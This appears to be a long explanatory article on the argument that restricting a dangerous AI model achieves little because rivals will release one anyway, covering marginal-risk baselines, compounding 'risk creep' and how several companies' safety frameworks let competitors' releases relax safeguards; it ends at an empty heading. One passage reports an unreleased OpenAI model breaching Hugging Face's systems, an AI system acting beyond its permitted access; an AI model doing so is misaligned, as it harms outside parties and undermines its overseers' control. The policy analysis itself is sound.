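# "Rivals will release it anyway": the counterfactual argument against restricting an AI model alone

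## What is the argument that rivals will release it anyway?

An AI developer may suspect that one of its advanced models could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer can withhold the model, limit who may use it, or add protections against misuse. A common objection is that this achieves little when one developer acts alone, because a competitor will soon release a comparable model with fewer protections, and anyone bent on harm will use that one. The objection has some influence on practice. Several developers measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, which could weaken standards across the industry, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

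### What a developer decides

Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, now publish a safety policy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, dates the first of these policies to late 2023 and describes their structure as "if-then". If a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability, the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, screening its inputs and outputs, vetting users, monitoring, and protecting the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which a thief could copy and run without the other protections). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that the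 policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards fall short.

So a lot depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and developers often cannot tell. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts its tests into two kinds. Rule-out evaluations can show that a model is below a threshold because it fails tasks that require the ability in question. Passing them does not prove that the model is dangerous. Proving that requires rule-in evaluations, which are harder to run and typically involve trials with human participants. As models improve, they pass the rule-out evaluations, while the rule-in evaluations remain slow and inconclusive.

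Anthropic (2026) called the resulting gap a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. In February 2026 Anthropic also reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

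A developer in this position needs a default. It can treat the model as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, or make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as having crossed the threshold because the developer cannot rule that out.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic chose the precautionary course when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and had released every earlier model under ASL-2. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company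 had to apply the ASL-3 standard even to a model it had not yet determined to be far enough below that threshold.

The test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model show why the company could not make that determination. In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, while those who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would create significant additional risk. The result was below the lower threshold, but the company judged it too close to rule out the danger. That seems fair, given the small groups and a margin of 13 percentage points on each score, though written plans are also a weak proxy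 for what someone could do in a laboratory.

Other tests gave mixed results. The model scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score below 50% would have ruled the ability out and one above 80% would have counted towards ruling it in. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the 27 that Anthropic had set as its threshold. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error.

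Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for acting before it was settled whether the model was risky. The company wanted the protections ready before it might need them, and it wanted an early start because it expected to have to refine them in use. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk.

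Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, separate AI models that screen prompts and answers and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers, and it could exempt vetted users with a legitimate need. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and they add what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computation. The company kept open the option of returning to the less strict ASL-2 protections if further testing cleared the model. In July 2026, Anthropic was still applying ASL-3 protections to a later model, Claude Opus 5, which it treated as able to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

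### The argument in premises

Someone who doubts that such a decision does much good can reason like this:

1. A rival will soon offer a model of comparable capability.
2. The rival's safeguards will be weaker.
3. The harm depends on whether the capability is available anywhere, and not on how many developers sell it.
4. Restriction costs the developer and its users something.

Therefore a developer that restricts its model alone buys little safety at a considerable price.

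The conclusion depends on all four premises. If no rival can match the model for several years, restricting it keeps the capability out of reach for that long. If a rival does match it but guards its own model equally well, a would-be misuser has no easier route. If each additional seller adds to the danger, removing one reduces it. If restriction had no drawbacks, a developer might as well restrict the model even when it doubted the benefit.

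The second premise is most plausible when the rival releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, because its developer can then no longer restrict its use. Anthropic noted in a footnote to its own policy that users could probably remove or bypass safeguards by training the model further, so a model with public weights might be unable to pass the tests that ASL-3 required. The third premise fits a determined individual with one goal, who needs only one capable model and gains little from a second. It fits less well where harm comes from ordinary use by many people.

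Companies say fairly little about the fourth premise. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found no safety policy that openly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards, although safeguards can be expensive and slow to build. It also points out that a reputation for safety can attract customers. The Frontier Model Forum said more directly that a developer that holds to a fixed standard of risk could handicap its own development if others proceed with less. Anthropic had a clear commercial interest at stake. Claude competed directly with ChatGPT and, as Perrigo noted, brought in over $2 billion in annualised revenue, and Kaplan said the company did not want its safety measures to affect customers. Restrictions can also harm users. When a classifier blocks a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist loses a useful answer,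 and this brings no benefit if the would-be terrorist has simply gone to another model.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and counterfactual impact

Discussions of the argument easily confuse three ideas, and an invented example helps to separate them. In it, two developers, A and B, have equally capable models. The table gives the chance that someone causes a certain kind of catastrophe within a year, depending on which models are available without restrictions.

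| Unrestricted models available | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 |
| A's only | 5 in 1,000 |
| B's only | 5 in 1,000 |
| Both | 5 in 1,000 |

The last row is the third premise in numbers: once one model is available, the other adds nothing.

Absolute risk is the total risk, here 5 in 1,000 once either model is released. Williams and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them, and that comparisons are usually easier. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, is one such comparison. A's model adds 4 in 1,000 in a world with neither model, but zero in a world that already has B's. Because the same model can produce both figures, a statement of marginal risk means very little without its baseline.

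Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if an actor does something and what would have happened otherwise. If B releases its model whatever A does, the chance of catastrophe stays at 5 in 1,000 when A restricts its own, so A's decision has no counterfactual impact. If B would have held back, the same decision lowers the chance to 1 in 1,000. Counterfactual impact can differ from marginal risk because A's decision may change what B does. Suppose B's model is already on sale. A's marginal risk against that baseline is zero. But if A's restraint persuades B to restrict its own model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, a reduction that the marginal risk figure doesn't include.

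The sceptic's case is somewhat stronger when the restriction is a precaution, because the developer does not know whether its model is dangerous. If A thinks there is a one in two chance that it is, and the figures in the table hold only in that case, then A can expect to prevent at most 2 in 1,000 by restricting, rather than 4. A loses the customers and blocks the legitimate questions whether or not the model is dangerous.

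### Futility and perverse effects

People who say that rivals will release it anyway may mean either of two things. The futility version is that restricting a model has no counterfactual impact, or too little to justify the restriction. Williams and colleagues write that a company might ask why it should spend time and money on safeguards that don't make the world noticeably safer.

The perverse-effect version is that restriction makes matters worse. In the example, A's restriction might let B take over the market and then cut corners on its next model, raising the chance of catastrophe from 5 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the clearest statement of this argument. The passage dates from the February 2026 rewrite, in which the company stopped promising to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever others did. Anthropic argues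 that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. Anthropic presents this scenario as likely enough to prepare for, and states that it has not yet happened.

The two versions need different evidence. Futility is a claim about supply and about the people who would misuse a model. Supporting it requires evidence on how quickly rivals catch up, how well their safeguards hold, and how readily would-be misusers switch from a restricted model to a rival's (substitution). Which company has the most customers hardly matters for futility, but it matters a great deal for the perverse effect. Defenders of the perverse effect have to show that restraint makes a developer lose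 its position, that less careful developers take its place, and that the careful developer was doing something valuable with its lead, none of which would follow even if every would-be misuser switched models.

There is also some tension between the two versions. The futility version depends on one developer making almost no difference, while the perverse-effect version depends on the loss of a careful leader doing great damage. A person can consistently believe both, but probably about different measures, for example that a filter on weapons questions is futile and that a long pause in development is harmful. Anthropic's warning is about a pause. It reported that it had managed to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards, which include its filters, on its own "at reasonable costs". That counts against extending the perverse-effect version to such safeguards, but not against the futility version, since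 a measure with reasonable costs may still achieve nothing.

Critics of the argument have three main replies. First, some would-be misusers will not know of the rival's model or will not manage to switch to it. Second, even a short delay before anyone else offers the restricted capability is valuable, because it gives people time to prepare. Third, rivals may follow the developer that restricts first, as Anthropic hoped when it wrote of a "race to the top".

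## What should a new model's risk be compared with?

A developer can make the same model look dangerous or nearly harmless by changing what it compares the model with. Researchers brought marginal risk into AI policy during a dispute over open-weight models, which they mostly compared with tools that people already had.

### Marginal risk and open-weight models

At the start of 2024, some researchers warned that open-weight models would help people produce disinformation, scams and biological weapons. Others expected the same models to benefit science and competition. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief that urged both sides to consider the risk open models add beyond that posed by closed models or older technologies.

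Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a method. They take one kind of misuse at a time, and an analyst who follows them has six things to do:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
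4. Look for evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Their biological example shows why the second step matters. An open model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding what they would need for a biological attack. About a year later, in Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. The studies measured different things, so the change may not be as large as it looks. Still, an analyst has to repeat the comparison as models improve.

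Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, but not that the studies were wrong.

They then tried the method on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, non-experts can then use the adapted model easily, and good defences are hard to find. They stated three assumptions behind the judgement about software: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them to update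 their security practices, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The judgement was about the models of early 2024, so anyone applying it to later ones should check the assumptions again.

The US government adopted the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that an executive order had called for. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published it in July 2024. The report counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from search engines, other non-AI technology and less capable AI models. It also had to come from future models and add to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download.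 NTIA included the last condition because restrictions work best on models whose weights are not yet public.

NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open-weight models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, and to monitor them instead.

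It also acknowledged a weakness in the approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release. This matters for precautionary designation because a developer that waits for proof that its model adds risk may get that proof too late to act on it.

### Why developers compare

Older industries often set absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do,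 not how likely anyone is to be harmed.

A limit like aviation's requires an accident record, which AI models lack. Comparing risks requires less evidence. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. They often cannot find out how many of either system's answers are correct, because the outcomes emerge late or never, but they can still compare the two systems.

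Comparing a model with existing tools also helps a developer decide which safeguards to build. If a model gives a would-be poisoner only information available in any library, filtering that information protects nobody, however frightening the model's answers look. A developer that considered only the answers would put its effort into the wrong safeguards.

### Four possible baselines

Williams and colleagues list four baselines that people use for AI models: human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 show how much the choice matters.

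Anthropic compared the model's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with those of experts. This human baseline helps to show whether a model could stand in for an expert whom a would-be attacker cannot hire. It does not show how much more the model would help the attacker than other tools would.

The planning trial, which averaged 25% without the model and 63% with it, was closer to a comparison with a past date. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy in mid-2025 used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model's risk before safeguards.

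Suppose Anthropic had added a third group, whose members used a competitor's best model and averaged 57% (an invented figure). The average score with Claude Opus 4 would still have been 2.53 times that of the internet-only group, but only about 1.1 times that of the third group. Someone who saw only the second ratio might think there was little to guard against.

Comparing a new model with the developer's own previous one can be equally reassuring. Testers have good reason to make this comparison, because it shows what has changed since the last release. In 2024, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version. But the previous model is a flawed standard for deciding whether a release is safe enough, because if it was too dangerous to release, an equally dangerous successor would still look acceptable.

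Comparison with a competitor's model is the most disputed of the four. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. They mention a partial precedent in biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more fairly low. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, are under strict official oversight.

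*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, rejects the idea as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, a risk that other laboratories' carelessness would not reduce.

A reader's comment under *Marginal risk is BS* gives an example with three developers and an independent probability of 80% for each. If that is each developer's chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 80% with one developer, 96% with two and 99.2% with three. Measured against the other two, each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points. All three could truthfully report that small figure while a disaster was almost certain. The figure shouldn't reassure anyone, because it is small only as a result of the danger from the other two developers.

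### Before and after modern AI

For policy, the most important difference between baselines is whether they include other modern AI models. In a workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call a world without such models, for example one with only the technology of 2023, a pre-AI baseline. The name is a little loose, since people were already using chatbots in 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a riskier one, while the pre-AI baseline stays fixed.

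Alaga and Chen reviewed frontier developers' safety policies and found that the developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Amazon's policy, for example, compares a model with other public research and "existing tools", which, as Williams and colleagues point out, might include other companies' models. The policy doesn't make clear whether they are included. If they are, the baseline changes with every competitor's release, but otherwise it may hardly change at all.

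Two developers could both say that they assess marginal risk and mean quite different tests, because the term is used in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "marginal" assessments with "static" standards, using "marginal" only when the baseline moves. Alaga and Chen also apply the term to comparisons with a fixed 2023 baseline.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and publish more about the factors that contribute to risk. They worry that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each new model may appear safe enough by itself while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

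### Ten small increases

For example, suppose developers follow a rule that a new model may add at most 10% to the risk of the riskiest model already available. Ten models come out one after another, whether from one company or ten, and each adds the full 10%.

| Release | Increase over the riskiest model available | Risk compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 10% | 1.10 times |
| 2nd | 10% | 1.21 times |
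| 5th | 10% | 1.61 times |
| 8th | 10% | 2.14 times |
| 10th | 10% | 2.59 times |

If ten releases each raise the risk by 10% of its current level, every release passes, but the risk ends at about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰). The increases compound because each is a percentage of a level that earlier releases have already raised. If the allowance were always 10% of the starting level, the same ten releases would raise the risk to 2.0 times that level.

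If developers had measured each release against the starting level of risk, the same 10% allowance would have ruled out the second release, which was 21% above that level. Looser limits would also have taken effect before the last release. A limit of 50% above the starting level would have ruled out the fifth release, and a limit of twice the starting level would have ruled out the eighth.

Unlike those in the example, real models will not all use the full allowance, and better defences could lower the risk between releases. But nobody can measure a 10% difference in the risk of a catastrophe. With groups as small as those in Anthropic's planning trial, an increase of 20% could easily be mistaken for one of 10%, and ten increases of 20% would multiply the risk by about 6.2.

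The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual growth "risk creep". It also warns that one irresponsible developer can raise the baseline for everyone at once. Suppose that in the example, after the third release has brought the risk to 1.33 times its starting level, a careless company releases a model that raises it to 3 times that level. The next developer could then raise it to 3.3 times and still satisfy the rule, although the same model would have failed badly before the careless release.

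### The European transport rule

European transport regulation shows that a moving baseline does not have to allow risk to rise. Under its GAMAB principle (French for "globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Ziosi et al. and Williams et al. both mention the principle as a precedent for marginal risk in AI.

GAMAB is much stricter than the rule in the example. It allows no increase in risk, so there are no increases to compound. It also compares a new system with the state of the art, whereas a post-AI baseline compares a new model with the riskiest one available. When one railway installs a safer signalling system, the standard for the next railway rises, but an AI developer using a post-AI baseline can ignore a competitor's safer model.

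A new railway line often replaces an old one and removes its dangers, and the same is true of the business processes that Chen and colleagues have in mind. A new AI model, however, usually joins the models already in use. Even a model that is exactly as risky as the last one may therefore add to the total risk, if more people end up using risky models.

### The case for a moving baseline

There is still a sensible argument for letting the baseline move. Suppose the tenth model in the table has open weights, and another developer now has an equally capable model. This eleventh model's risk is 2.59 times the original, so a developer with a fixed baseline would have to add strong safeguards. But anyone can download the tenth model, and if everyone who wants to do harm would use that one, safeguards on the eleventh prevent no harm. NTIA's third condition reflects much the same reasoning, since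 it leaves out risks that existing open-weight models already pose.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that dangers also change for reasons that have little to do with AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for instance, an attacker today would be more dangerous than one in 2023 even without a new model, and someone who carelessly compared today's risk with 2023's would attribute the difference to the model. The Forum also doubts that developers could keep to a fixed standard for long without rules that bind the whole industry.

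This defence works for a decision about one safeguard on one model, but it gives no reason to think that a world at 2.59 times the original risk is acceptable. A developer needs a moving baseline to find out whether its safeguard would prevent anything, and a fixed one to find out how far the risk has already risen. It can publish both figures, which would be 2.53 and 1.1 in the invented version of the planning trial.

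The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which developers promise to keep their standards at least as strict as those now used across the industry, and to share enough information for others to do the same. That would stop safeguards from getting weaker, but the risk could still grow if models became more capable while safeguards stayed the same.

Alaga and Chen also advise developers to prepare to reduce the *combined* risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. That would probably take several developers acting together. In the example, withdrawing the tenth developer's model would lower the risk only from 2.59 to 2.36 times its starting level, and nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are open.

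## Which companies let a rival's conduct lower their own safeguards?

Some safety policies contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has released. Williams and colleagues, who work with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London research organisation, counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

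These six commitments differ widely. OpenAI has a section on the subject, while Amazon has a phrase that may not cover other companies' models. The table compares the clauses and includes more than one version where a company changed its wording.

| Company and version | What triggers the clause | What may change | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to prevent it | Anthropic's restrictions on itself | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Not specified |
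| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards required at that threshold | Not specified | The overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's share |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Safeguards in that area of risk | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | The change itself, and evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are still stricter |
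| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Whether Google adopts its own protocols | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | Security levels | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Whether the model counts as critical | Not specified | Not specified |
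| Meta, April 2026 | The same, but for only part of the critical threshold | Whether the model counts as critical | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | A report on each release, with reasons |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | The level of danger assigned to the model | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | Whether the model crosses a threshold | Not specified | Not specified |

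"Not specified" describes the clause alone, since a company may have general rules about who approves a release and what it publishes.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly judge how dangerous a model is without considering competitors, and consider competitors when they choose the safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider competitors earlier, when they judge how dangerous the model is.

### Anthropic's emergency exception

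Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a narrow exception under which the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor whose reckless scaling would probably lead to imminent global catastrophe if nobody stopped it, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic was prepared to accept more risk from its own model to stop the bad actor, which is different from the futility argument that its safeguards would have become pointless.

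The clause that Anthropic introduced in October 2024 and kept in May 2025 was much broader. It applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was on track to do so imminently, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk for the world. It did not require a bad actor or an emergency. Anthropic "might" then lower its own required safeguards, because its share of the added risk would be small. Anthropic could act on a forecast, before the other developer had released anything.

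In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to consult governments before loosening its restrictions. Under the later clause, it would instead lower its safeguards and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not promise to remain safer than the developer it was responding to. The clause did not specify who would decide to lower the safeguards. According to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough under the policy's general rules.

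This policy was in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. If a competitor had already crossed the same threshold without equivalent protections, the clause would have allowed Anthropic to consider weaker protections. But Anthropic was not certain whether its own model had crossed the threshold, and it would normally know less about a competitor's. It rewrote the policy again in February 2026, including its commitments for when rivals take fewer precautions.

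### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, but added a marginal-risk clause only in the second version, in April 2025. That version divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

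If another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in the same area of risk. A competitor's carelessness about cyberattacks would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI must also meet four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms what the other developer has done.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
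3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. Fortune's account fairly describes what the clause permits, if the clause's conditions are added.

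The first condition is hard to meet because developers may keep some safeguards confidential, and an outsider cannot always infer them from a model's answers. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explains how a company would assess a competitor's model. OpenAI can treat its own model as dangerous as a precaution if it cannot rule the danger out, but it cannot relax the resulting safeguards on a mere suspicion that a rival's model is equally dangerous and poorly protected.

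The fourth condition is weaker than it may look. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 60%. OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective. If the rival then fell to 40%, OpenAI could follow it to 41%. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Under its general procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

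OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary release decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", reviewing other companies' models above the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The four conditions do not apply here, and OpenAI does not explain how much the baseline counts. The group must still find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But if it expects less benefit from a safeguard because a competitor lacks one, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards without announcing anything.

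### OpenAI's revisions in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has no marginal-risk clause. OpenAI commits that if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, it will not deploy the model until further measures have reduced that risk. In the framework, OpenAI also confirms that it has made precautionary designations.

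OpenAI kept the April 2025 clause when it made this addition. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Both policies apply, which probably limits how OpenAI could use the clause. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under its law, and OpenAI has named the newer policy as its framework. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard because of a competitor, it would still have to keep the remaining risk within the levels that are acceptable under the newer policy. However, OpenAI has considerable discretion over what is acceptable, so the limit is loose.

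In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the older framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds, many of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company suspected that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI had paused some Astra work pending stricter security controls.

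The problems that prompted these measures were in OpenAI's own models, though Jakob Pachocki, its chief scientist, also spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability, which meant stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolated environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and defences against misuse after release. OpenAI was therefore adding safeguards in 2026, but a company rewriting its policy could still keep, tighten or drop a clause that lets it remove them.

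### Google DeepMind's narrower clause

In the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The first version, from May 2024, had no such caveat. The change came close to making the whole framework a conditional commitment. Google did not specify how many organisations had to take part, or which protocols it would drop if too few did.

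Google removed that sentence in the third version, published in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). It kept a more general statement that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also wrote that it might adjust its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than other publicly available models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweighed the risks.

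Security levels concern the protection of a model's weights against theft. The case for taking rivals' models into account is relatively strong here, because a thief gains almost nothing by stealing Google's weights if an equally capable model has open weights. The case is weaker if the rival's model is only less well guarded, because the thief still has to break in somewhere, and two poorly guarded companies offer two chances to succeed. Google's wording covers both situations. That wording is from September 2025 and may not be the latest, since Google updated its announcement of the framework in April 2026.

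### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a series of events that could end in catastrophe. A model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without it. As METR quotes the policy, Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not mitigate the risk.

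Suppose developer B has released a model that can guide an amateur through making a known biological weapon, and developer A then finishes one that can do the same.

Under OpenAI's framework, A would compare its model with the tools available in 2021. By that standard, the model gives a novice meaningful help, so A would classify it as High and have to apply the corresponding safeguards. B's model would not affect that classification. It would matter only if A later wanted to relax the safeguards, and A would then have to meet the four conditions and announce what it was doing.

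Under Meta's 2025 test, A would consider whether the attack could happen without its model. Because B's model is available, it could, and A's model would not be classed as critical. A would have no change to announce, because it would not have relaxed any safeguard. If A and B had released their models on the same day, each could have pointed to the other's, and neither model would have been critical. Meta's test thus included the premise that rivals will supply the capability anyway, and applied it before any safeguard was due.

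In practice, Meta's "uniquely enable" test may have been less permissive than this. Meta also undertook not to release models that reached a lower threshold, called "high", which depended on how much a model helped with a threat scenario. Williams and colleagues also found it unclear how Meta applied the "uniquely enable" test. But the 2025 framework covered only models that exceeded the abilities of the most advanced ones. Read literally, that excluded a model that only equalled a competitor's best.

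### Meta's second version

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that policy on 7 April 2026. Its main standard is whether a model would "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model that uniquely enables the scenario is instead an "essential controlling factor". Two companies' models can both be material factors, so one company could no longer avoid the threshold simply by pointing to the other's model. Meta also widened its definition of frontier AI to include models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, regardless of what competitors have built.

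At the same time, Meta softened the consequences of crossing a threshold. In 2025 the measure for a critical model was "Stop" and for a high one "Do not release". These became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". A model now counts as dangerous more easily, but Meta can go ahead with it if it shows that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta gives example figures for what would be enough, and they don't depend on what a competitor's model does. On one set of questions about biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting round its safeguards.

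The old test still applies in one part of the critical threshold. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deploying it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. B's release could still keep A's model from meeting the second condition. But A's model would normally count as high risk, and A would need safeguards before deploying it.

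Meta's choice of baseline is less consistent. Its framework covers only "net new" outcomes, which nobody can bring about with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. An outcome can therefore still count as net new if a competitor's chatbot already makes it possible. But Meta's glossary describes uplift studies, experiments on how much a model helps people, as comparisons with a group that has textbooks, the internet and *existing AI models*. As in the invented version of Anthropic's planning trial, a tester who followed the glossary could find that a model adds little because a competitor's model already helps so much.

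The new policy makes Meta's decisions easier to examine. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either can approve deployment after the safeguards have been assessed. Meta promises a report with each closed or open release, giving its reasons and its test results for comparable models, so an outsider could at least see which competitors it had in mind. It may withhold trade secrets from the report.

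### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

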